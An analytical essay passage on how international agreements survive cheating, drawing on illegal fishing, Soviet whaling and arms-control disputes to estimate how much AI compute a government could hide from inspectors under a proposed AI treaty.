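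### The global figure

In the most often quoted estimate, *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing*, Agnew, Pearce and colleagues (2009) put illegal and unreported fishing at 11 to 26 million tonnes a year, worth $10 billion to $23.5 billion. They examined 292 fisheries in the waters of 54 countries and on the high seas, set a lower and an upper bound for each from surveillance, trade data, stock assessments and expert opinion, and scaled the result up to the rest of the world. Hidden catches averaged 18 percent of reported catches in 2000 to 2003, and about 37 percent off West Africa. The problem was worse in badly governed countries, but the price of the fish and the size of a country's waters made no significant difference.

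The estimate covers fisheries that supplied only 46 percent of the reported world catch, and its data end in 2003. Agnew and colleagues also had little confidence in their figures for the north-west Pacific, where illegal catches seemed to be rising fastest.

Le Billon and colleagues' newer estimate is 8.4 to 15.4 million tonnes a year for 2015 to 2019, worth $6.2 billion to $12.2 billion. It covers illegal trade rather than illegal catch, and it depends on an assumption about how much of the unreported catch enters that trade. The two ranges also overlap, so they cannot show whether illegal fishing has declined. Satellite radar gives some reason to suspect that both are too low. Only about a quarter of the fishing vessels longer than 15 metres that radar detected between 2017 and 2021 were publicly broadcasting their position, although vessels that don't broadcast may be fishing legally.

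Individual fisheries have better records than the world as a whole.

### Eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets the quota for bluefin in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean. In 2006 its scientists advised a catch of around 15,000 tonnes, but the governments set the 2007 quota at 29,500 tonnes. ICCAT estimated the unreported Mediterranean catch that year at 28,600 tonnes, a figure cited by Agnew and colleagues. With the reported catch, the total was about 61,000 tonnes, twice the quota.

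Even the legal catch was too large. The stock model in *Atlantic Bluefin Tuna* estimated that the sustainable yield was about 25,000 tonnes a year and that the spawning stock had fallen to a third of its 1950 level.

ICCAT responded by cutting the quota in steps, to 13,500 tonnes in 2010 and slightly less in 2011. It also shortened the season, put observers on boats and required documents that follow each fish from the net to the buyer. Outside pressure helped, as when Monaco proposed in March 2010 to ban international trade in Atlantic bluefin under the treaty that protects endangered species. Governments voted the proposal down, but a ban would have destroyed most of the market, since Japan bought around 80 percent of the traded fish.

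The stock recovered quickly. *More landings for higher profit?* reports that the quota rose from 13,500 tonnes in 2014 to 23,655 tonnes in 2017. It then rose to 36,000 tonnes in 2020 and is now about 48,000 tonnes a year. Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026) reported that members were not due to change it at their November meeting.

This recovery is some evidence against the 57 percent estimate. If the estimate were right, fleets would have taken roughly 30,000 tonnes a year from 2008 to 2011, more than the sustainable catch calculated with the stock model, and the stock should have struggled to rebuild. But several good breeding years might explain the recovery even if the estimate is right. Some cheating certainly continued. In 2018 police in Europe arrested 79 people in one operation against illegal bluefin trading and seized more than 80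 tonnes of fish.

ICCAT's record with yellowfin tuna is worse, though the overfishing is not secret. Bylett's *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* (2026) reports that fleets have exceeded the total limit for 12 years running and that members failed again in November to agree how to divide it. Without agreed shares, it is hard to hold any one government responsible for the excess. Oceana, The Pew Charitable Trusts and WWF's *Call for the ICCAT to support stronger transparency and anti-IUU measures* (2026) welcomed the stronger port checks that ICCAT adopted in 2025 but asked ICCAT to agree a scheme for boarding and inspecting vessels on the high seas.

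### Southern bluefin tuna

Japan, Australia and New Zealand have managed southern bluefin, a related species, through their own commission since 1994. Japan's quota was 6,065 tonnes a year. In 2006 a review of the Japanese market found that far more southern bluefin had passed through the auctions than Japanese boats had declared.

Estimates of the hidden catch differed. The auction figures need adjusting because traders sell some fish twice and others without an auction. Richard McLoughlin, who ran Australia's fisheries agency, said that Japan had taken 12,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year for two decades and had hidden about 178,000 tonnes in all. Japan admitted to exceeding its quota by about 1,800 tonnes in 2005 and disputed the rest. It also questioned how accurately Australia's tuna farms reported their own catches.

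The members responded without agreeing on how much Japan had overfished. Japan accepted a cut in its quota to 3,000 tonnes a year for five years, giving up about 15,000 tonnes in total. That is eight times the overfishing Japan admitted and less than a tenth of what Australia alleged.

The cheating also cast doubt on Japanese boats' catch rates, which scientists had relied on heavily to judge how the stock was doing. They had just finished designing a formula for setting quotas from such data, and they had to shelve it and start again. The commission adopted a new formula only in 2011. Since 2010, every southern bluefin that members sell has needed a numbered tag and a trail of documents.

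At that time the spawning stock was down to about 5 percent of its size before fishing began. By the 2023 assessment it had grown to 23 percent. The members cut the total quota to 9,449 tonnes in 2010, and it is 20,647 tonnes in 2026.

### Barents Sea cod

Norway and Russia have jointly set the Barents Sea cod quota since the 1970s. Brown (2026), in *The Teetering State of Norwegian-Russian Management Cooperation of Northeast Arctic Cod Stocks*, explains that neither can manage the fish alone because young cod grow up in Russian waters and move to Norwegian waters to spawn. Norway therefore lets Russian boats catch the larger cod on its side so that they leave the young ones to grow.

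In the early 2000s, trawlers transferred large amounts of undeclared cod to cargo ships, which landed it in European ports. Norwegian officials mainly blamed Russian vessels. The figures below are in thousands of tonnes and come mostly from *Northeast Arctic cod (ICES subareas 1 and 2)*, the advice of JRN-AFWG, a working group of Russian and Norwegian scientists.

| Year | Scientists' advice | Agreed quota | Estimated unreported catch | Total catch |
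|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 181 | 395 | 90 | 535 |
| 2005 | 485 | 485 | 166 | 641 |
| 2006 | 471 | 471 | 67 | 538 |
| 2007 | 309 | 424 | 41 | 487 |
| 2008 | 409 | 430 | 15 | 464 |
| 2009 | 473 | 525 | 0 | 523 |
| 2013 | 940 | 1,000 | 0 | 966 |
| 2024 | 453 | 453 | 0 | 453 |
| 2026 | 269 | 285 | | |
| 2027 | 313 | 325 | | |

Between 2002 and 2008, boats in the Barents Sea concealed about 611,000 tonnes of catch, more than a full year's quota at the time. Stokke (2010), in *Barents Sea Fisheries*, judged that this endangered both the stock and the two coastal states' willingness to restrain themselves. In 2002 the governments also openly set the quota 214,000 tonnes above the advised level, more than twice what boats concealed that year.

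The main remedy was to control what boats could land in port. Some countries had already refused landings of fish caught outside the quota system, and *Trade Measures and the Combat of IUU Fishing* (Stokke, 2009) describes how these refusals grew into a joint scheme under the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission. From 1 May 2007, a foreign vessel could land frozen fish in a member's port only if its home government confirmed that it had a quota for them.

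The Norwegian government's *Winning the war on illegal fishing in the Barents Sea* credits the port rules with much of the decline, as do Agnew and colleagues. But the largest drop, of 99,000 tonnes, came in 2006, before the joint scheme began. Earlier refusals, Norwegian pressure on Russia or fear of the coming rules may explain it. The size of the hidden catch is also uncertain. Agnew and colleagues say it fell from 50 to 20 percent of the reported catch, while Aanes and colleagues put the peak at 35 percent. According to BarentsObserver's *Overfishing down 84 percent*, Norway's fisheries minister said in 2009 that overfishing had fallen by 84 percent since 2005, from about 100,000 tonnes a year. The working group's figures imply a fall of 91 percent.

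The zeros in the table probably miss some concealed catches too. *Illegal fishing* (2023) describes overfishing of quotas and black-market sales within Norway's own cod fishery over the previous decade.

The stock has since shrunk for other reasons. The spawning stock in 2025 was about 330,000 tonnes, the lowest since 2000 and well below the 460,000 tonnes at which the two countries' rules call for lighter fishing. In most recent years, few young cod have survived. A rule that normally limits quota changes to 20 percent a year also kept fishing too heavy while the stock was falling. The two countries had nearly eliminated known cheating, but they still overfished by following their own rules.

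The governments also keep setting quotas above the scientific advice. SeafoodSource's *Norway, Russia agree on Barents Sea quotas for 2026* describes this year's quota of 285,000 tonnes as a compromise between the scientists' figure and a higher one. For 2027, the Institute of Marine Research advised no more than 312,667 tonnes in *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026), but the two countries agreed on 325,000.

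Norway and Russia reached their fisheries agreement for 2027 in October, although Norway had barred the vessels of two large Russian fishing companies from its ports and waters in 2025. Bye (2026) writes in *Norway and Russia Have Reached a Fisheries Agreement for 2027* that the ban made the talks difficult for a second year. Evidently, both governments still consider the fishery more important than the dispute.

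### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission set quotas for Antarctic whaling from the late 1940s. Between 1948 and 1979, Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales around the world and did not report about 180,000 of them. In the Southern Hemisphere, they killed more than 48,000 humpbacks and reported roughly 2,700.

Soviet whaling crews kept two sets of books, a false one for the International Whaling Commission and a true one for Moscow. They over-reported some species they could legally hunt, such as fin whales, presumably to account for the oil they brought home. They cheated for economic rather than military reasons. Soviet planners set output targets, crews earned bonuses for beating them, and protected whales counted toward the targets like any others.

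In two Antarctic seasons, from 1959 to 1961, the fleets killed almost 25,000 humpbacks south of Australia and New Zealand. Whalers on Australia's east coast suddenly found hardly any whales and closed their stations in 1962. Scientists could not explain the crash from the reported catches. Humpback populations can grow by at most about 11 percent a year, so replacing losses of 12,500 a year would have taken a population of more than 110,000 whales, far more than there were.

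Members of the International Whaling Commission had discussed placing foreign observers on one another's factory ships since the 1950s, but did so only in 1972, and illegal whaling then fell sharply. The Russian biologist Alexei Yablokov made the true Soviet catches public in 1993. The proof came from biologists who had sailed with the fleets and kept the real figures, just as proof of the Soviet germ weapons came from insiders.

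Legal whaling contributed to the collapse along with the Soviet catch. Until the 1960s the commission set quotas far above what the stocks could sustain, and fleets from several countries had been depleting the stocks for decades. The commission survived the collapse and eventually replaced commercial quotas with a moratorium that took effect in the mid-1980s. Humpbacks off eastern Australia now number in the tens of thousands again. North Pacific right whales have not recovered. They had been protected since the 1930s, but Soviet fleets killed hundreds of them in the 1960s, and only about 30 survive in the eastern part of their range.

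### Leaving room for cheating

A commission that expects cheating can lower the quota to allow for it. If a stock can sustain a catch of 150 tonnes and the fleet usually catches 50% more than its quota, a quota of 100 tonnes brings the actual catch to 150 tonnes.

Lowering quotas to allow for cheating shifts catch from the countries that comply to those that cheat. Suppose two countries have equal quotas, and one complies while the other takes 50 percent too much. To keep the total at 150 tonnes, the commission must give each a quota of 60. The honest country then gets 60 tonnes and the cheat 90, whereas each would have had 75 if both had complied. If the honest country notices and begins to cheat at the same rate, the total rises to 180 tonnes and the commission must lower the quotas further. An AI agreement that lowered its ceiling on declared chips to allow for hidden ones would have the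 same problem.

In practice, margins have therefore been small or have covered catches by outsiders. For 2018 to 2020, the southern bluefin tuna commission set aside about 300 tonnes a year for boats from countries that had not joined. Members can share this reduction more easily because none of them gains from the outsiders' catch.

Commissions have found it easier to include hidden catches in their calculations than to deduct them from the quota. ICCAT's scientists added their estimates of unreported bluefin to the official figures, and the Barents Sea scientists did the same with cod. In the 1990s, the Whaling Commission's scientists went further. They designed a quota formula and tested it in simulations of a hundred years of whaling, including cases where governments had reported only half of their past catches. The formula had to protect the stock even in those cases. The members accepted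 it in 1994 but have never used it to permit commercial whaling, partly because they could not agree on how to inspect the whalers.

### Why the fish came back and many of the whales did not

| | Limit or reported catch | Estimated real catch | Time before others had a measure of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern bluefin, 2007 | 29,500 tonnes | about 61,000 tonnes | under ten years |
| Southern bluefin, Japan, yearly | 6,065 tonnes | 12,000 to 20,000 tonnes (Australia's claim) | about 20 years |
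| Barents Sea cod, 2005 | 485,000 tonnes | 641,000 tonnes | a few years |
| Southern humpbacks, Soviet fleets | about 2,700 whales reported | more than 48,000 whales | over 30 years |

Early discovery helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since southern bluefin recovered after about 20 years of concealment. The tuna commission also had more time to respond, because a female bluefin releases millions of eggs in a season, while a humpback usually has one calf every two or three years. The tuna commission had decades to act, but the whaling commission had only about two seasons to protect the humpbacks south of Australia. That was too short for a body that met once a year and relied on its members' own reports.

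The size of the violation relative to the stock also mattered. Cod boats exceeded their quota by about a third at the worst point, which the stock could withstand for a few years. Soviet whalers, by contrast, killed 18 times as many southern humpbacks as they declared.

Governments could also detect illegal fishing when the fish were landed or imported. Nearly all of the valuable bluefin went to Japan, and the illegal cod had to reach a European port, so a few governments could stop the trade without patrolling the open sea. Soviet factory ships, by contrast, processed their whales on board and took most of the products home, out of sight of foreign customs officers, so only an observer on the ship could have counted the whales.

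## Treaties that broke, and what survival shows

The Biological Weapons Convention, the fishing commissions and the customs of espionage have all survived much cheating. But anyone who studies only agreements that lasted will overestimate how much cheating an agreement can survive. Suppose governments sign 100 treaties, and members cheat lightly on half of them and heavily on the rest. Each year, a treaty has a 2 percent chance of ending if the cheating is light and an 8 percent chance if it is heavy. After thirty years, about 27 of the first group and 4 of the second would be left. A historian who looked only at these 31 would see four treaties that survived decades of heavy cheating, but not the 46 that ended.

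A fairer test includes agreements that ended or nearly did. In four well-known cases, the United States accused the other side of cheating or left the agreement.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A nationwide missile defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so the ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edge, facing outward. In July 1983 an American spy satellite spotted one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that it had been under construction for several years.

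Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In December 1986 a Soviet official, Vitaly Katayev, conceded in an internal note, now published by the National Security Archive, that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward. Earlier that year the CIA had correctly worked out that the radar closed a gap in the early-warning network and that its builders had put it near existing transport to save money. That analysis stayed secret until 2000. In public, Americans worried that the radar could direct a nationwide missile defence.

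The Reagan administration considered declaring the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to abandon the ABM Treaty. In July 1988 the national security adviser, Colin Powell, told the president in a memorandum that the administration's advisers were split. That summer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*, the administration declared new nuclear arms agreements, which Moscow wanted, "impossible" until the Soviet Union levelled the radar. Moscow at one point offered to dismantle it if the Americans promised to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, but Washington held out for unconditional demolition.

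In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, gave in. Arms Control Wonk (2019) points out that he needed a treaty on strategic weapons. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly admitted the violation and implied that the military had misled the country's civilian leaders, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. Demolition began in May 1990. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew so it could build missile defences.

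### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let each side test those from a fixed launcher on land.

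Russia used this exception to hide a banned missile, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a 2018 statement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Russia probably began developing the missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, as if it were meant for ships, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

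The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. They first raised it with Moscow in May 2013, the Arms Control Association reported, and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation and asked how the Americans had got their information. It acknowledged the missile only after Washington published the missile's name in late 2017, and then said the range was within the treaty's limit. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, partly because American missile-defence launchers in Romania might be able to fire banned cruise missiles.

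In January 2019 Russia offered to display the missile if the United States would demonstrate what the launchers in Romania could do. Washington said it would accept only the destruction of the missile and its launchers. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice.

Russia kept the programme hidden for perhaps three years, and the United States took another eleven to decide what to do about it. In that time Russia finished testing the missile and fielded several battalions. The Americans had detected the violation early enough to respond, as their Cold War standard of adequate verification required, but they responded too late to stop it. The breach was one reason the United States left the treaty. President Donald Trump also complained that it did not bind China.

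Even in its last years, the INF Treaty probably still restrained missile deployments. Liang's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (2025) describes what happened after it ended. The US Army sent a new ground launcher, which could fire a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned, to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Russia used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile against Ukraine and put it into mass production. In August 2025 Russia also dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such weapons in a region, a promise NATO had never believed. The war in Ukraine may explain much of this, but while the treaty was in force, the United States had fielded no such launcher and Russia had denied having any such missile.

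### Disputed explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither side ratified it for sixteen years, although both said they would respect the limit. The Americans estimated the size of Soviet tests from their seismic waves, and by the early 1980s some tests seemed to exceed the limit.

The dispute was about geology. The rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of an explosion's energy than the rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Analysts disagreed about how much to correct for this. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 when an explosion becomes ten times larger, so a correction that is 0.2 magnitude units too small makes a 150-kiloton test look like a 280-kiloton one.

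In January 1984 the White House accused the Soviet Union of violating five provisions of arms control treaties and of "almost certainly" or "probably" violating four more (Fred Kaplan, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, Boston Globe, 1985). It rated Soviet nuclear tests a likely violation of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Many seismologists disagreed, and in 1986 the CIA adopted a method that gave lower estimates of the tests' yields. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in December 1990 with a new protocol that allowed such on-site measurements.

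The charge was probably mistaken. The limit survived because both governments could keep observing it while they argued, but the charge helped delay ratification and gave critics of arms control another reason to say that Moscow always cheated.

### Leaving a partner that complied

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six other governments, including the United States, to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, far below what a bomb needs. American officials said the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, giving other governments more time to respond.

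Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear deal's limits. Twice in 2016, Iran held more heavy water, which some reactors use, than the deal allowed. The excess was less than one percent each time, and Iran shipped it abroad. The United States left the deal anyway in May 2018. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them openly, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent.

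| Agreement | Violation | Time to detection | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | One large radar in a forbidden place, later admitted | Several years after construction began | Six years of pressure, tied to other treaties | Soviet Union demolished the radar; treaty lasted until 2002 |
| INF Treaty | A banned missile, later several battalions; Russia denies it | About three years after development began | Private protests from 2013, public accusation in 2014 | United States left in 2019 |
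| Threshold Test Ban | Tests over 150 kilotons alleged, probably wrongly | None proved | Delayed ratification, then joint measurements | In force from 1990 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Heavy water less than 1 percent over the limit | Found by routine inspection | Iran exported the surplus | United States left in 2018 |

The size of a violation was a poor guide to whether the agreement survived. The ABM Treaty survived a breach that the Soviet Union eventually admitted, while the United States left the Iran deal when there was hardly any breach. The governments that left had all decided their agreement was no longer worth keeping. Four cases, all with the United States as a party, cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an agreement can end for reasons no inspector could have found.

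### How much compliance is enough

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. They compared treaties to speed limits. The average driver on an American highway might go ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police leave most speeders alone. The authorities try to keep speeding within bounds, and Chayes and Chayes think treaty members should treat violations the same way.

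They thought it impossible to measure how often states comply. Nobody could say, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They assumed that states usually mean to comply. Officials follow established rules because recalculating the costs and benefits every time takes effort, and the people who negotiated a treaty have usually made sure that it suits their government. In their view, most breaches happen because the text is vague, because a government cannot control its own companies and citizens, or because change takes time. They therefore expected talking, technical help and openness to do more good than sanctions, which are costly and hard to organise.

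Chayes and Chayes use the Krasnoyarsk radar as an example of tolerance. The radar was a deliberate breach of a security treaty, but it did not threaten the basic bargain that neither side would build a nationwide missile defence. The United States therefore pressed hard for a remedy and never seriously considered leaving. Even when Reagan wanted to develop defences in space, his administration tried to reinterpret the treaty, because abandoning it would have done more political damage.

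A treaty can survive some cheating, but it may collapse past a tipping point. Members who sense that the point is near will act to prevent a collapse. In 1989 the parties to the treaty on trade in endangered species banned the ivory trade. Japan, a major buyer, had a legal right to exempt itself, but the ban would have meant little if it had done so. The United States and several European countries pressured Japan until it accepted the ban.

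The limits of acceptable behaviour can also drift. Before Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union had built similar radars up to 400 kilometres from its borders, which was arguably still on the edge of the country. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build the next one 700 kilometres inland. The United States also tested limits in the 1970s, when it put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work despite its promise not to hide weapons from Soviet satellites. These small steps fit the pattern in A and B's game, where tolerating some cheating made each further addition harder to deter.

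A weakness of the argument is that a good compliance record may mean only that nobody has yet found the violations. Chayes and Chayes themselves wrote that members of the whaling convention had "complied fully with the quotas" and that whales declined because the quotas were too high. Their article appeared in spring 1993, the year the true Soviet catches became public.

### Why easy agreements last

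In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance is usually high but denied that this shows enforcement is unimportant. They asked readers to imagine a school orchestra that plays no more wrong notes after its rehearsals are cut. The orchestra may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise tend to avoid treaties that they expect members to break. Most treaties therefore ask for little that members would not have done anyway, and so need little enforcement.

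Their tariff model shows why deeper agreements are harder to sustain. Two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent can agree to cut them, but each gains by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of the agreement. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 percent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

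The same thing can happen to A and B. Suppose a deeper agreement gives each side 4 points a year instead of 3, but raises the gain from a year of cheating from 2 points to 6. A cheat then loses 27 points instead of 18 if the agreement ends, and the detection probability needed to deter cheating doubles, from one in nine to two in nine.

Downs and colleagues found that most American arms agreements since 1945 were shallow. The second SALT treaty, for example, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. They regarded the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, as the most ambitious arms agreement ever made, and it had the worst record of cheating. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia were about 20 percent heavier than announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics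 discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected.

Some of their naval evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite the battleship Yamato as 95 percent heavier than announced, but Japan began building it after leaving the treaty. They also list two American aircraft carriers that weighed about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted ships, but the United States argued that another clause allowed the extra 3,000 tons, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

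Trade is better evidence for their claim that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, an accused country could veto a ruling against it. When governments agreed on much deeper commitments in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

Both camps cite the campaign against oil pollution by tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international body limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could check, and discharges ran from three to over thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 it required new tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never mixed with oil. Compliance with that rule was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes argue that members can raise compliance by changing a rule until they can monitor it. Downs and colleagues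 reply that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, because the penalty was usable once inspectors in port could see whether a ship had the tanks. Limits on chips are similarly easier to check than limits on research.

The INF Treaty was one of the few deep arms agreements. It set no penalties, yet in 1996 Russia appeared to be complying. Downs and colleagues were reluctant to count this against their theory, because the Soviet system that had wanted the missiles no longer existed and they suspected that the treaty required less of the new Russia than it seemed to. Within about a decade Russia wanted such missiles again and began to build them in secret, as the theory would predict for a deep treaty without a credible threat of punishment.

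### What a broken promise costs

Many scholars think reputation enforces treaties, because a government that breaks one looks unreliable and others hesitate to sign the next one with it. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that the effect is so broad. They noticed that the same state often has a good record with some treaties and a bad one with others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference.

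Downs and Jones compare a state to a teenager who has reliably looked after a neighbour's house for years and then builds a bad website. The neighbour will not hire the teenager to teach programming but will still hand over the house keys. Likewise, a breach should damage a state's reputation only for agreements that face similar pressures and that the state values no more than the one it broke. Downs and Jones could find almost no examples of a breach in one field ruining a state's reputation in all the others. The United States threatened to keep China out of the World Trade Organization over human rights because it wanted to change China's behaviour, not because it thought a government that jails dissidents would break trade rules.

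Russia's missile fits this narrower view. Eighteen months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States agreed to a five-year extension of New START, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Russia presumably valued that treaty more than the one it had broken. The US judgement was not entirely sound, since Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Reputation could also mislead the members of an AI agreement. Downs and Jones describe work by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds a good reputation while little is at stake and exploits it when the stakes are high. A government could keep every promise about AI for years while secret work would gain it little, then cheat when a new algorithm made a breakout possible.

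### Keeping a violation quiet

Concern for reputation can deter cheating only if other governments hear about the cheating, and a government that discovers it may prefer to keep it secret. Suppose A, B and C have an agreement, and A discovers that B is cheating. If A can make B stop, publishing the evidence helps, because C learns that cheating does not succeed. If A cannot make B stop, publishing may do harm. C may feel threatened by B's programme and start its own. It may also conclude that cheating is more common and less shameful than it had thought, as Popitz feared would happen in a society that learned of every offence. In that case, if C would otherwise comply, A does better to keep quiet.

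Declassified records suggest that American governments often reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. They concealed what they knew about the programmes of Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq, because in each case they thought they could not stop the programme and that publicity might lead other countries to follow. Only Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty at the time, so the others broke an emerging norm against new nuclear powers rather than a promise they had made.

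By 1969 U.S. officials had concluded that Israel had a bomb and that nothing would make it give the weapon up. They feared that Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection or bombs of their own, and that countries as far away as Japan and Sweden might reconsider their decisions not to build nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought that public knowledge of the weapon was almost as dangerous as the weapon itself. When the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, visited that September, the two governments apparently agreed that Israel would neither test nor announce a bomb and that the United States would stop pressing it.

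South Korea got the opposite treatment. In 1975 American officials found that it was moving toward a nuclear weapon. They knew it depended on American loans and military protection, so they leaked the story to the press and threatened to cut both. In January 1976 South Korea suspended talks on buying a plant that could have produced plutonium. With Brazil and Argentina, Washington doubted that pressure would work but saw little risk that others would copy them, so it spoke openly.

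Favouritism toward allies does not explain the pattern well, since South Korea was an American ally and India and Iraq were not. But there are only 13 cases, and the main evidence for what the United States could have stopped is what American officials wrote at the time, which may partly have been an excuse for doing nothing.

Such secrecy makes compliance look better than it is, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's early record is another that overstates it. Secrecy can also prompt new violations. If C knows that A sometimes hides violations, A's silence no longer reassures C, which may start its own programme in response to cheating that never happened. An independent inspectorate that had to publish everything would avoid this, but it would also publish the violations that nobody can reverse. The problem would not arise in a pact between the United States and China alone, because there would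 be no third party to mislead. The coalition in the MIRI draft would have many such parties, most of them relying on what the two leading members chose to tell them.

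## How much AI development could be hidden, and what it could achieve

In many of the examples with A and B, each government hid a programme a tenth the size of a full one, a round number that made the sums easy. For AI, several researchers have looked for a realistic figure by estimating how many chips inspectors would miss and how fast a covert project could advance with them.

### The chips that exist

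By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, a post by the research organisation Epoch AI. Probably 12 to 16 million of them were running, because new chips take months to install. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which would put today's total near 50 million. Epoch bases its estimates on company accounts and press reports, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two, according to *AI Chip Sales*.

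Most of this compute would be easy to find. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no power to inspect anything, yet in September 2026 its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 percent of the world total. Inspectors would have to spend most of their effort on the smaller sites and on chips that no seller can account for.

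### Chips that have already gone missing

American export controls give some idea of how many chips get past a government that is trying to stop them. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute and a third of China's.

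Epoch estimated the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers that journalists had found by the volume each seemed to sell. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000.

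The two results are close, but both depend on a guess about undetected trade. On the export side, Epoch assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, a rate based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It treated anything from 10 to 80 percent as plausible, and the low end implies eight times as much smuggling as the high end. Many of the allegations are also unproven. The largest concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors announced the arrest of one of the company's co-founders (Fortune 2026), who has pleaded not guilty.

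Customs records support the same conclusion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Researchers also compared customs records to estimate the hidden bluefin tuna catch, and their estimates varied greatly depending on which country's records they used.

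A smuggled chip is not necessarily hard for a treaty inspector to find. Dealers can legally sell these chips inside China, so the owners have little reason to hide them from Chinese officials, who could declare them under an agreement. But a government hiding chips from a treaty partner would have far more resources than the smugglers, who were mostly private traders. The smuggling figures are most useful for judging sales records, which Plan A would use to trace chips outside the giant data centres. By the end of 2025, those records probably no longer led to the real owners of about 3 percent of the world's compute.

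### What a government might keep back

A MIRI researcher guessed that inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would miss chips equivalent to between 10,000 and 500,000 H100s. The researcher stressed that nobody knows the true number, but expected it to fall as hidden chips wore out and inspectors kept looking.

Plan A's figures seem to contradict each other. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, which leaves 1.5 percent hidden. But in the scenario's branch with a covert project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

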